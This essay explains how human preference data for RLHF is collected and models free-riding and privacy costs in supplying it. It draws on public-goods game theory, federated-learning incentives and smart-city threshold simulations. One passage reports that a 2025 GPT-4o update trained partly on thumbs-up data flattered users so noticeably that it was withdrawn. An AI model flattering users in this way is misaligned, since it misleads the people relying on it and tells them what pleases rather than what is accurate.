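# Free-riding and privacy costs in crowdsourced preference data for AI training

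## How human preferences reach an AI model, and why people might not supply them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes an AI model towards answers that people prefer. It uses preference data, which records which of two or more answers a person judged better, or what rating a person gave to one answer. Developers use RLHF where no rule can determine what a good answer is. A program cannot check whether a story is engaging or advice is kind in the way it can check a sum, so a person has to read the possible answers and judge them. A contributor is anyone, paid or unpaid, who supplies such a judgement.

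A better-tuned model benefits all its users, including those who have never judged an answer. Economists have studied such goods since the 1950s and usually predict that people will supply too little of them, because each person can enjoy the result and leave the work to others. Judging answers may also reveal something about the person judging, such as the illness they were asking about. How far either consideration explains the supply of preference data is an open question.

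### One comparison from start to finish

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. A developer first trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. The developer then collects preference data and uses it to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Finally, the developer tunes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

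Lambert's lecture slides, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, illustrate the human part with two models' responses to the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem rhymes regularly and describes the fish finding new joys every day. The other is looser and plays on the fish's three-second memory. Neither poem is the correct answer, so a reader can only say which is better.

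How people record their preferences depends on the project. On compar:IA, a French government site where the public can compare chatbots, a visitor types a request and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for several turns, then votes for one model or declares a tie. The site names the models only after the vote, as *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains. Projects that pay for judgements tend to ask for more. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each pair of answers on a six-step scale, with a further option to reject both, and asked for a written reason of 10 to 50 words. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart.

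What usually reaches the reward model is smaller than all this: a request, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The reward model gives each answer a score. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choice. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the rhyming poem scores 1.5 and the looser one 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, meaning the reward model predicts that 73% of judgements will favour the rhyming poem. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. In training, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the reader's actual choice. If the reader picks the looser poem, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, compared with 0.31 for the expected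 choice. Training then raises the looser poem's score relative to the other. The push on the scores is nearly three times as strong as it would have been after the expected choice (0.73 against 0.27).

After many thousands of such adjustments, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large stock of requests, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the language model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. One reader's opinion of a goldfish poem changes the model's behaviour only very slightly, but the change reaches everyone who uses the model, and the reader gets no more of it than anyone else.

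The number of human judgements developers need also depends on how often they train new models and how much of the judging they give to another AI model. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the answers being compared come from the model under training or a close relative of it, so a new model calls for new comparisons. He also reports that academic studies find machine-made preference data performs comparably to human data, but that the leading developers still pay for human data and treat it as a competitive advantage.

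### Who supplies the judgements

Much preference data comes from paid annotators. A developer typically contracts with a data vendor, which recruits annotators and delivers their judgements in weekly batches. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks. Individual workloads vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 3,603 annotators in five countries contributed to the Community Alignment dataset, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

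Annotators are paid for their work, but rates vary widely. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median hourly rate that platforms advertised on 4 December 2026 for legal, medical and financial experts ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another, for roles open to US residents. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys even more. These figures are advertised rates, not earnings, and cover AI training work in general, of which comparing answers is one part. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on US data workers, lists low wages, waiting for work and unpaid training time among their problems.

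Annotators may reveal little through their judgements, but the platform they work on can expose them. The Community Alignment project, for example, told annotators to keep identifying details out of what they wrote. In October 2026 the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the data vendor Scale AI (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). Scale AI runs Outlier, a platform for more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people at work, recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, and that workers must hand over identity documents and a video of their face. Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. As of early November,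 regulators had not established any wrongdoing (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

A second source of preference data is people who rate answers while using a product. ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. A click takes about a second, but it also shares the conversation, which may be about something private, such as a rash. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, in which the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

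In return, OpenAI offers the prospect of more accurate, safer models that are better at solving the user's own problems. The user would get most of that improvement anyway from other people's ratings. Ratings do affect models, sometimes for the worse. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes, probably including the thumbs signal.

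Other people give judgements to build a dataset that anyone can use. In the OpenAssistant project, over 13,500 contributors wrote requests, composed replies as if they were the assistant, labelled messages for quality and ranked competing answers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 461,292 quality ratings in the dataset. The work took more effort than clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, since writing a good reply often required outside research. Contributors got points, places on a leaderboard and, if they wished, public credit by name. They could also use the dataset, as could people who had contributed nothing.

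Visitors to the French site have less to do, and they immediately get two answers to their question. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site had collected over 600,000 requests and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Both projects carry a different kind of privacy risk from a commercial product. A company may keep a rated conversation on its own servers, but strangers can read and copy the text in an open dataset, and nobody can retrieve those copies. OpenAssistant told its contributors plainly that the dataset would be public and had them flag messages that contained identifying details.

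A volunteer here means any unpaid contributor. This includes both ChatGPT users who rate responses with a thumbs up or down and OpenAssistant enthusiasts, although the two groups have little else in common.

### Public goods, free-riders and privacy costs

Suppose the 200 households of a small district keep a web page of reviews of local doctors that anyone can read. The page is a public good, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep anyone out. If the district limits the page to subscribers with a password, it becomes a club good, which members can still share without loss but non-members can't use. A household that reads the reviews but never writes one is a free-rider, someone who benefits from a shared good without contributing to it.

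Writing a review of a doctor takes time and reveals to the neighbours which doctor the writer has been seeing. A review of a psychiatrist reveals more than a review of a dentist. A contribution's privacy cost is the expected harm or discomfort from what it reveals.

Suppose one more review is worth 10 cents to each household, or $20 to the whole district, and costs the writer $4 in time and $2 in privacy. The district would gain a net $14 if somebody wrote it. But the writer would bear $6 in costs for a personal benefit of 10 cents, so a household that considers only its own interests will not write it. This is under-provision, which means that supply is below the amount at which one more unit would cost as much as it is worth to everyone combined.

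If the privacy cost rises to $18, the review would cost $22 and be worth $20. It still goes unwritten, but now the district is better off without it. A missing contribution is therefore not enough to show under-provision, because when privacy costs are high enough, keeping a judgement private is the right choice for everyone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem is likely when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, each member loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute. The result may be that nobody produces the good, or that some people produce too little of it while the rest ride free. Preference data exists, so only the second outcome can apply to it. *The Free Rider Problem* also warns against tying the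 problem too closely to public goods. Free-riding requires only a good that a group produces and the belief that one can have it without helping, so tax evaders can free-ride on a public health service even though a hospital could turn them away. The theory may therefore apply to a company's chatbot whether or not the preference data behind it is a public good, which depends on who holds the data and on what terms.

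### Free-riding and shirking

Shirking, in which an annotator takes the fee and clicks at random, is a different problem from free-riding, though people also call it that. A shirker has agreed to do a job and adds noise to the data, while a free-rider has promised nothing and leaves a gap in it. A buyer who detects shirking can at least withhold payment.

It is hard to tell whether someone is answering preference questions carefully. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that annotators differ among themselves and that no true label exists against which to check each answer. Someone who prefers the odd goldfish poem may be careless or may just like it. Buyers can mix in golden questions, which are test items whose acceptable answers they already know. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to use these to motivate annotators beforehand instead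 of cleaning up the data afterwards. Tracking like that alleged at Outlier could also expose a shirker, but everyone in the pool would lose more privacy.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data and found that this reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Not all of that inconsistency is shirking, because some people have no settled opinion on what they are asked and make one up on the spot in good faith. Either way, the number of judgements collected can overstate how much has been learned about human preferences.

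### What would count as an answer

The theory of free-riding predicts that people will contribute fewer unpaid judgments than the total benefit to users would justify, and that this shortfall tends to grow with the size of the group. It also predicts that the people who contribute will be those for whom judging is a small burden or who stand to gain unusually much from a better model. Evidence that power users of a chatbot rate responses no more often than occasional users, or that people give generously with nothing to gain, would cast serious doubt on the basic version of the theory.

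Privacy has to be tested separately, because laziness, indifference or a button that nobody notices could equally explain a low rate of contribution. If privacy concerns hold people back, those with sensitive conversations should rate less often than others, and people should rate more often when a developer reduces what each rating reveals. Nobody appears to have run that test on preference data, so part of the evidence has to come from other kinds of personal data. Does the theory of public goods predict how much people contribute and who contributes, and does privacy explain the missing contributions?

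## A model of voluntary contribution with a privacy cost

A household deciding whether to write one review of a doctor faces a yes-or-no choice. Most economic models also let people choose how much to give, and in a voluntary contribution game they give to a good that everyone enjoys. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one would gain by changing only their own. In the simplest voluntary contribution game, nobody gives anything in equilibrium.

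### The linear game

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993) describes a small voluntary contribution experiment. An experimenter gives four students $5 each, and each student privately puts any part of it into an envelope for a group project. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A student who puts in $1 gets 50 cents of it back, whatever the others do, so each student always earns more by keeping the money. Each ends up with $5 if everyone keeps the money and $10 if everyone gives it all. If three give everything and the fourth gives nothing, the three end up with $7.50 each and the fourth with $12.50.

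The general formula, as Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, write it, is

payoff = r(w − g) + mG

where *w* is the money a player starts with, *g* is what the player gives and *G* is what the whole group gives. A dollar kept is worth *r* to its owner, and a dollar given is worth *m* to every member of the group. Giving is a personal loss when *m* is smaller than *r*, and a gain for a group of *n* people when *nm* is larger than *r*. Both are true when 1/n < m/r < 1.

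The doctor reviews meet this condition when a review costs its writer $6 and is worth 10 cents to each of 200 households. The ratio *m/r* is then 1/60, which lies between 1/200 and 1. The higher privacy cost raises the writer's cost to $22 and lowers the ratio to 1/220, which is below 1/200.

The linear game is a poor tool for studying privacy. If people already give nothing, a higher privacy cost can't make them give less, and a lower one changes nothing until the total cost of a review falls below the writer's own 10-cent benefit. The game also predicts that volunteers will supply no preference data, but they do supply some, and players in laboratory experiments usually give something too. Menietti and colleagues describe two changes that move the equilibrium above zero. Each further contribution can either cost the giver more than the last or be worth less to the group.

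### Adding a privacy cost

Both changes appear in a model that began with people who choose how precisely to reveal a fact about themselves. In *A Game-Theoretic Study on Non-Monetary Incentives in Data Analytics Projects*, Chessa, Grossklags and Loiseau (2015) consider an analyst who wants to estimate an average, such as the average weight of a population. A person can report their weight exactly, refuse, or add random noise to the figure. Less noise makes the average more accurate but reveals more about the person. Everyone can use the result, including those who refused.

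Chessa and Loiseau (2017), in *On non-monetary incentives for the provision of public goods*, extended the model to public goods in general, mainly to find out whether a minimum contribution would raise the total. Person *i* gives an amount λ_i (lambda) between 0 and 1, and ends up with

U_i = h(G) − p_i(λ_i)

Here *G* is the total that everyone gives, *h* is the benefit each person gets from that total, and *p_i* is person *i*'s cost of giving, which is a privacy cost in Chessa and Loiseau's main application. Nobody appears to have fitted the model to preference data, but adapting it is fairly easy, since λ_i could be the share of their conversations that user *i* rates.

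The model makes the following assumptions:

- Everyone gets the same benefit from the same total. The benefit always rises with the total but flattens out, so the first thousand ratings improve the chatbot more than the last thousand.
- With no contributions at all, everyone is extremely badly off. This rules out an equilibrium in which nobody gives.
- Costs differ between people, and each person's cost rises faster the more they give. A user might rate the goldfish poem first and the conversation about the rash last.
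- The very first bit of giving costs almost nothing.
- People care only about the benefit and their own cost, and they know everyone else's costs and benefits.

The last assumption is unrealistic for a chatbot, although in a large group each user needs only a rough idea of the total.

A user considering whether to give slightly more compares the extra cost with the extra benefit to themselves. Giving more pays as long as the benefit is larger, so the user stops where the two are equal:

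p_i′(λ_i) = h′(G)

Here p_i′ is the rate at which user i's privacy cost rises as they give more, and h′ is the rate at which one person's benefit rises as a result. Everyone gives something, because the first bit of giving adds almost no privacy cost and brings some benefit. Users with lower privacy costs give more, because their extra cost reaches h′(G) at a higher level of giving. A user whose extra benefit still exceeds their extra cost at λ = 1 gives 1.

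They all give too little, however. A slightly larger contribution benefits all *n* people, so the efficient amount is the one at which

p_i′(λ_i) = n × h′(G)

Chessa and Loiseau's proof that the model has only one equilibrium shows where the shortfall comes from. People who choose separately end up maximising h(G) minus the sum of everyone's costs, which includes everyone's costs but only one person's benefit. A planner who wanted the best result for the group would maximise *n* times h(G) minus the same costs.

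The finding that everyone gives something depends on the assumption about the first bit of giving. That assumption suits the weight report, which can begin as almost pure noise, but it suits chatbot ratings less well because a single click on ChatGPT can share a whole conversation. *Enhancing voluntary contributions in a public goods economy* (Chessa and Loiseau, 2024) drops the assumption in a later version of the model, and anyone whose privacy cost from a first contribution would exceed its benefit to them then gives nothing. *Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that in the standard model of charitable giving, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the population grows. Andreoni took this as a sign that the model was missing other motives for giving.

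Theory therefore doesn't establish how many people will contribute, but it gives a clearer indication of who will. In both versions of Chessa and Loiseau's model, people with lower privacy costs give at least as much as people with higher costs.

### An example with 100 users

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Each user's benefit is ln G, where G is the total contributed by all users. The privacy cost of contributing λ is cλ²/2, where a larger *c* means a higher cost for that user. As a user contributes more, the benefit rises at a rate of 1/G and the cost at a rate of cλ.

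If *c* is 1 for everyone, each user gives until λ = 1/G. The users are identical, so *G* is 100λ. Substituting gives λ² = 1/100, so each user gives 0.1 and the total is 10. The efficient total requires λ = 100/G, which gives λ = 1 and a total of 100, so the users supply a tenth of what would be best for them as a group.

At the equilibrium, giving slightly more would raise a user's privacy cost at a rate of 0.1 and the combined benefit to the 100 users at a rate of 10. Each user's net benefit is 2.30 (ln 10 minus a cost of 0.005), compared with 4.11 if everyone gave the full amount of 1. Full giving would not last, because a user who cut back from 1 to 0.01 while the other 99 still gave 1 each would lose about 0.01 in benefit and save 0.5 in cost.

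Now suppose that half the users talk to the chatbot mostly about illness or debt, and that this extra privacy cost raises their *c* to 4. The low-cost users each give 1/G and the high-cost users 1/(4G). Adding up the two groups,

G = 50/G + 50/(4G) = 62.5/G

so *G* is the square root of 62.5, or about 7.9. Low-cost users give 0.126 each, up from 0.1, because a smaller total makes another rating more valuable to them. High-cost users give 0.032 each. They are half of the users and supply a fifth of the ratings. Even if they refused to rate anything, the total would fall only to about 7.1, since the others would make up part of the loss.

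The efficient total also falls, to about 68, because some ratings are no longer worth their privacy cost. In the efficient outcome, low-cost users now give 1 each and high-cost users give about 0.37 each.

The total of 7.9 is about 92 short of the 100 that would be best if nobody had the privacy cost. Removing that cost without ending free-riding would recover about 2 of the 92, while ending free-riding without removing the cost would recover about 60. The other 32 are ratings that, like the $22 doctor review, would cost more than they are worth to everyone combined.

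In this example, better privacy helps far more after a developer has solved free-riding. Removing the extra privacy cost adds only 2 to the total while people are free-riding, but it would add 32 if everyone were already giving the efficient amount.

### How much depends on the chosen functions

The benefit and cost functions in the example are invented, and other choices give different totals. The table below repeats the calculation with three alternatives. Each case has 100 users, and the extra privacy cost raises *c* from 1 to 4 for half of them.

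| Benefit to each user | Cost of giving | Equilibrium total, with extra privacy cost | Equilibrium total, without it | Efficient total, with it | Efficient total, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln G | cλ²/2 | 7.9 | 10 | 68 | 100 |
| −1/G | cλ²/2 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 18 | 22 |
| G/10 | cλ²/2 | 6.3 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| ln G | cλ¹⁰/10 | 59 | 63 | 93 | 100 |

Chessa and Loiseau use the benefit −1/G for estimating an average. It flattens out faster than the logarithm, so even the efficient total is small. The benefit G/10 doesn't flatten at all, so a low-cost user gives 0.1 whatever anyone else does. Nobody makes up for the high-cost users, and removing the extra privacy cost raises the total by 60% instead of 26%. In the last row, the cost is very low until a user has rated most of their conversations and then rises steeply, so most users give a lot and free-riding does much less damage.

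In all four rows, removing the extra privacy cost closes about 2% to 10% of the gap between the actual total and the best possible one. The result that free-riding accounts for most of the gap is therefore not specific to the logarithm.

This result depends heavily on the cost of contributing that remains once the extra privacy cost is gone. In the example, everyone has a remaining cost, *c*, of 1, which might represent time, effort and ordinary reluctance. With the functions in the first row and the same *c* for everyone, the equilibrium total is the square root of 100/c. If *c* fell to 0.01, self-interested users would supply the full 100. A thumbs-up takes almost no time, so privacy could be nearly all of its cost, and removing the privacy cost might then close most of the gap. That is less likely for a project that asks for as much work as OpenAssistant did. The example shows that free-riding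 can matter far more than privacy, but whether it does for a particular kind of preference data depends on costs that nobody seems to have measured.

The benefit also rises smoothly with contributions in all four rows. In a threshold game, the good is provided only once enough people have contributed, so a single contribution can determine whether the good is provided, which changes the calculation.

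### Recent models of data sharing

Most recent work on this problem concerns organisations that pool data, often through federated learning, in which participants such as hospitals train a shared model without handing over their raw data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) describes the same conflict as in the chatbot example. Each participant bears the costs of its own contribution, including privacy risk, while the resulting model benefits every participant.

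In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) also subtract a cost of collecting data from a benefit that flattens out. In one of their examples, a participant who wants 10 data points collects all 10 if the other participant collects none, but only 5 if the other collects 5. To discourage this free-riding, they propose that each pair exchange data one for one, so that someone who collects nothing receives nothing. That could work for two hospitals with records to swap, but chatbot users benefit from one another's ratings only through the model.

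Free-riding can be much worse in these models than in Chessa and Loiseau's. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) cites an earlier result that almost nobody contributes any data when everyone gets the shared model unconditionally. This can happen even if the cost per data point is constant. Suppose that a data point costs one participant $1 and everyone else $2, and that all of them value the model equally. The first participant adds data until another point is worth only $1 to each of them. Nobody else contributes, because a point would cost them $2. Chessa and Loiseau's users all contribute something because their costs start near zero and rise.

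Alkarmi and colleagues assume that people who stay out don't get the model, which makes the model a club good. People who can take part may still prefer to let others supply most of the data.

Rivalry can reduce contributions further. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), a study of federated learning among competing organisations, finds that an organisation supplies only the minimum when it would lose more by helping its rivals than it would gain from the shared model. AI developers that treat their preference data as a competitive advantage are in a similar position, although their users are not.

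### When one person's data cannot replace another's

In Chessa and Loiseau's model, only the total matters, so a rating from one user is as good as a rating from another. Real data often isn't interchangeable. Procaccia and colleagues trained a classifier on handwriting data from two sources, keeping the amount of data fixed and varying the mix. Over 100 repetitions, the classifier made fewer errors on data from the first source as that source's share of the training data increased.

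Their theoretical example has two participants, Alice and Bob. Of Alice's cases, 98% are of kind A and 2% of kind B, and Bob's proportions are reversed. Each needs a model that handles both kinds. If each labels one case, there is a 96% chance that the two cases cover both kinds. If Bob contributes nothing, Alice has to label about 160 cases to have the same chance of finding a B. This wasteful arrangement is an equilibrium, because Bob already has what he needs and Alice would lose it if she labelled fewer cases. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that in some situations even the best equilibrium requires many times more labelling than cooperation, and that in others there is no equilibrium in which each participant settles on a fixed amount.

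Alkarmi and colleagues account for such differences with a weight for how useful each participant's data is to each of the others. They note that privacy needs can create differences in quality, because people who want more privacy add more noise to the data they share.

Suppose that in the 100-user example, ratings of sensitive conversations improve only the answers to sensitive questions, ratings of ordinary conversations improve only ordinary answers, and each user cares about only one kind of answer. The two halves then play separate games. The 50 ordinary users supply about 7.1, and the 50 users with sensitive conversations, whose *c* is 4, supply about 3.5. Removing the extra privacy cost would double the supply of sensitive ratings to about 7.1, whereas it raised the total by only about a quarter when all ratings were interchangeable.

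Free-riding is still the larger problem, since the efficient supply of sensitive ratings would be 25 even with the extra privacy cost. But nobody else supplies the ratings lost to the privacy cost, and the people who bear that cost also get the worse answers. A developer that counted only the total number of ratings could easily miss this.

### Five predictions

The model leads to five predictions that evidence about real contributors can support or contradict.

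1. **The total is too low.** Under-provision is difficult to check directly, because it requires knowing both what a rating is worth to all users and what it costs the person giving it.

2. **People with low costs or high benefits give more.** Chessa and Loiseau assume equal benefits, but their condition extends easily to people who differ. In the first version of the 100-user example, someone who benefits twice as much from the chatbot gives twice as much. Someone with twice the benefit and twice the cost gives the same as everyone else. Heavy users may benefit more and also have more private conversations to protect, so comparing them with light users could be misleading.

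3. **Each person gives less as the group grows.** Another contributor raises the total and so makes everyone else's next contribution less valuable. With 100 identical users, each gives 0.1 and the total is 10. With 10,000, each gives 0.01 and the total is 100, while the efficient total rises from 100 to 10,000.

4. **Lower privacy costs raise giving.** The increase in the total is smaller than it first appears, because each person responds to the others' extra giving by easing off. Halving *c* for all 100 users raises the total by 41%, from 10 to about 14.

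5. **Each person gives less when others give more.** If a developer buys 10 units of ratings from paid annotators and adds them to the 100 users' 10, the users cut their own giving to about 6.2, and the total is 16.2 instead of 20. The effect can be stronger. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007), in *Twenty surprising years of BBV*, describe a well-known 1986 model in which a tax on givers that pays for the public good reduces their voluntary gifts by the full amount.

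The predictions about group size and other people's giving depend on the benefit rising more slowly as contributions grow. If the benefit is instead G/10, people give the same amount regardless of how many others there are or how much they give, but the total is still too low. Evidence against these two predictions would therefore count against this version of the model but would not rule out free-riding.

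The prediction about privacy costs is a weak test of the theory of public goods, because almost any theory of human behaviour predicts that people do more of something when it has fewer drawbacks. How people respond to others' contributions is a better test. The theory predicts that people rate fewer answers when others rate more, whereas someone who rates for fun would have no reason to cut back, and someone who follows the crowd would rate more.

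## The smart-city simulations of privacy, fairness and welfare

In Chessa and Loiseau's model, every contribution improves the service a little. Other services need a certain amount of data to work at all, and gain nothing from data beyond that amount. In *Volunteers in the Smart City*, Bennati, Dusparic and colleagues (2018) simulated two such services, a live traffic map and a scheme for charging electric cars. They compared several contribution strategies, which are rules that decide who contributes in each round, and measured how each affected privacy, fairness and the users' overall benefit.

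### The threshold game

In each round, each user *i* can make a contribution that is worth v_i to the service and costs the user c_i. If the contributed values add up to at least a threshold τ, the service works and every user gains *G*. Otherwise every user loses *B*. Contributors bear their own costs in either case.

Suppose four drivers share a traffic map with a threshold of 5, and *G* and *B* are both 10.

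| Driver | Value of the driver's data | Cost of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 |
| Cara | 2 | 2 |
| Dan | 1 | 1 |

Dan's payoff depends on what the other three do.

| Data from the other drivers | Dan contributes | Dan keeps his data |
|---|---|---|
| Too little, even with Dan's | −B − c = −11 | −B = −10 |
| Enough only with Dan's | G − c = 9 | −B = −10 |
| Enough without Dan's | G − c = 9 | G = 10 |

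If the others have contributed 4, the map works with Dan's data and fails without it, so contributing leaves him 19 better off. In every other case, contributing leaves him 1 worse off and doesn't affect whether the map works. The same reasoning applies to any user whose cost is smaller than G + B, and Bennati and colleagues assume that a failed service is bad enough that every user's cost is below this amount.

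They stress that the theory predicts an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. None of the four drivers can reach the threshold of 5 alone, so sharing is wasted if the others give nothing. But *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) showed that when all contributions are the same size, it is also an equilibrium for exactly enough people to contribute. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (Chen, Tao and Yu, 2021) studied a similar game with unequal contributions. It proved that if people's rewards are large enough relative to what they give, it is an equilibrium for any group to contribute if the group reaches the threshold but would miss it if any one member dropped out.

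Three groups of drivers fit that description: Ann and Ben (total cost 5), Ann and Cara (6), and Ben, Cara and Dan (4). Each group leaves at least one driver free-riding, which does no harm because another contribution would add a cost and no benefit. Free-riding in a threshold game is therefore not a sign of under-provision.

Drivers struggle to settle who contributes, because each would rather leave it to the others and Bennati and colleagues' users can't communicate. Contributing at random works badly in a large group. Suppose 50 identical drivers each have data with a value of 1 and a cost of 3, and the threshold is 40. If they all contribute with the same probability, a driver is decisive only when exactly 39 of the other 49 contribute, which has at most about a 14% chance of happening. The expected gain from contributing is therefore at most 0.14 × 20, or 2.8. That is less than the cost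 of 3, so each driver does better by keeping the data. With five drivers and a threshold of 4, the chance of being decisive can be as high as 42%, and contributing can be worthwhile. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that equilibria in which people contribute at random disappear as the group grows. The 50 drivers can still reach an equilibrium in which 40 share and 10 don't, but only if they somehow settle who is in each group.

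Refunds would help. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) showed in *Provision of Public Goods* that voluntary giving can pay for a threshold good efficiently if contributors get their money back when the total falls short and everyone knows everyone else's circumstances. Bennati and colleagues cite this work as a basis for their model, but their users know only their own circumstances and get no refund. A collector can return money but can't undo a driver's disclosure of a location.

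### The traffic map and the charging scheme

For the traffic map, Bennati and colleagues used a 2011 travel survey from Atlanta that recorded cars' speeds second by second. Dropping short trips left 663 people in 377 households. They valued each reading by how much the car's speed had just changed, assuming that sudden braking reveals more about congestion than steady driving. A reading's privacy cost was highest at the start and end of the trip, which might be someone's home or workplace, and was lower in between.

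The threshold in the simulations was 80% of the number of users. Reaching it would take readings from 80% of users if each reading had a value of 1, the lowest possible, but from only 40% if the average value were 2. In the smallest simulations, with five users, the threshold was 4. A single user whose reading was worth 4 or more could then supply the map alone and would gain by doing so. Therefore, not every round had an equilibrium with no contributors.

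In the charging scheme, households share the renewable electricity left over from ordinary use, which is never enough to charge every car at once. A household contributes by delaying charging its car. Irish data on household consumption and wind power determined the threshold, which rose as electricity became scarcer. Each household's contribution had a random value and a random cost close to that value.

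This cost represents the inconvenience of having less charge in the car. Bennati and colleagues regard charging patterns as sensitive because they could reveal a household's working hours, but only the traffic map has a cost that represents privacy. The public good here is avoiding a blackout, which benefits every household whether or not it held back on charging. The spare electricity is not a public good in the usual sense, since charging one car leaves less for the next.

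### Central and local strategies

Under central optimisation, a central program selects the contributors. It looks for the group that reaches the threshold at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ c_i a_i, subject to Σ v_i a_i ≥ τ

where a_i is 1 if user *i* contributes and 0 otherwise. For the four drivers, the answer is Ben, Cara and Dan, at a cost of 4. The cheapest group is always an equilibrium, because a group with an unnecessary member would become cheaper without that member. Central optimisation therefore solves the problem of who contributes, but the program has to know every driver's value and cost, including those of Ann, whose data it doesn't use. With many users an exact search can take too long, so Bennati and colleagues used a faster method that finds a nearly cheapest group.

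Under the two local strategies, each user has a separate program that learns from its own experience. One of these strategies is aspiration learning, which Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011) analyse in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*. A program repeats its last action as long as the payoff exceeds an aspiration level, which slowly adjusts towards the program's recent payoffs. When the payoff is too low, the program may pick an action at random, with a probability that grows with the shortfall. With Bennati and colleagues' settings, a shortfall of 1 gives a 5% chance. Aspiration learning ignores the current value and cost, so it treats a driver leaving home the same as one halfway along a motorway.

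The other local strategy, Q-learning, takes the user's current value and cost into account. A small neural network receives both, scores the two possible actions, and learns from the payoff that follows. It could learn, for example, to keep readings private near home and share them on the motorway. Such programs can also get stuck in the equilibrium where nobody contributes, so Bennati and colleagues trained them beforehand to favour contributing. They say the effect fades quickly once the simulation begins.

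They compared these strategies with two baselines, one in which every user contributed in every round and one in which each user contributed with a probability of 50%.

### How the study measures privacy and fairness

Bennati and colleagues used six measures. The table applies them to two outcomes for the four drivers.

| Measure | Definition | Ben, Cara and Dan contribute | All four contribute |
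|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of the threshold covered, up to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficiency | Threshold divided by total contributions, or 0 if they fall short | 1 | 0.63 |
| Social welfare | Average payoff | 9 | 8 |
| Privacy | Share of users who disclose nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fairness in a round | Gini coefficient of the values contributed in that round | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Fairness over time | Gini coefficient of each user's total contributions so far | Depends on earlier rounds | Depends on earlier rounds |

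The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone contributes the same value and approaches 1 when one person out of many contributes everything, so a lower number means a fairer outcome.

The privacy measure depends on how many people share data, not on how much each of them reveals. A driver who shares a reading outside a clinic lowers the score by as much as one who shares a reading on a motorway. The fairness measures compare the value of people's contributions without accounting for what they lose by contributing. Two drivers who each contribute a value of 2 count as equal even if one of them has revealed a home address.

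Privacy and fairness within a single round also conflict by definition. Suppose 70 of 100 users each contribute a value of 1 and the other 30 contribute nothing. The privacy score and the Gini coefficient are both 0.3. The two are always equal when all contributors give the same value, so a strategy that lets more people keep their data private looks less fair in that round. Over many rounds the conflict can disappear, because people can take turns.

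### Results

Bennati and colleagues ran each simulation 20 times for 5,000 rounds, with populations of 5 to 50 users, and reported averages.

Central optimisation always reached the threshold and had the highest efficiency and welfare, but it gave users no privacy. The formula in the table would give it a privacy score above zero, since some users don't have to contribute. Bennati and colleagues give it zero because the central program needs everyone's information to choose contributors. The zero therefore depends on an assumption about how the program works, and a method that could choose contributors without exposing anyone's data would not have this drawback.

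Bennati and colleagues report that Q-learning failed to provide the service in about 2% to 3% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the success measure gives partial credit for near misses. For example, if a quarter of rounds fell 10% short of the threshold and the rest met it, the average score would be 97.5% despite a 25% failure rate. If failures really were as rare as reported, self-interested programs can keep a threshold service running almost all the time.

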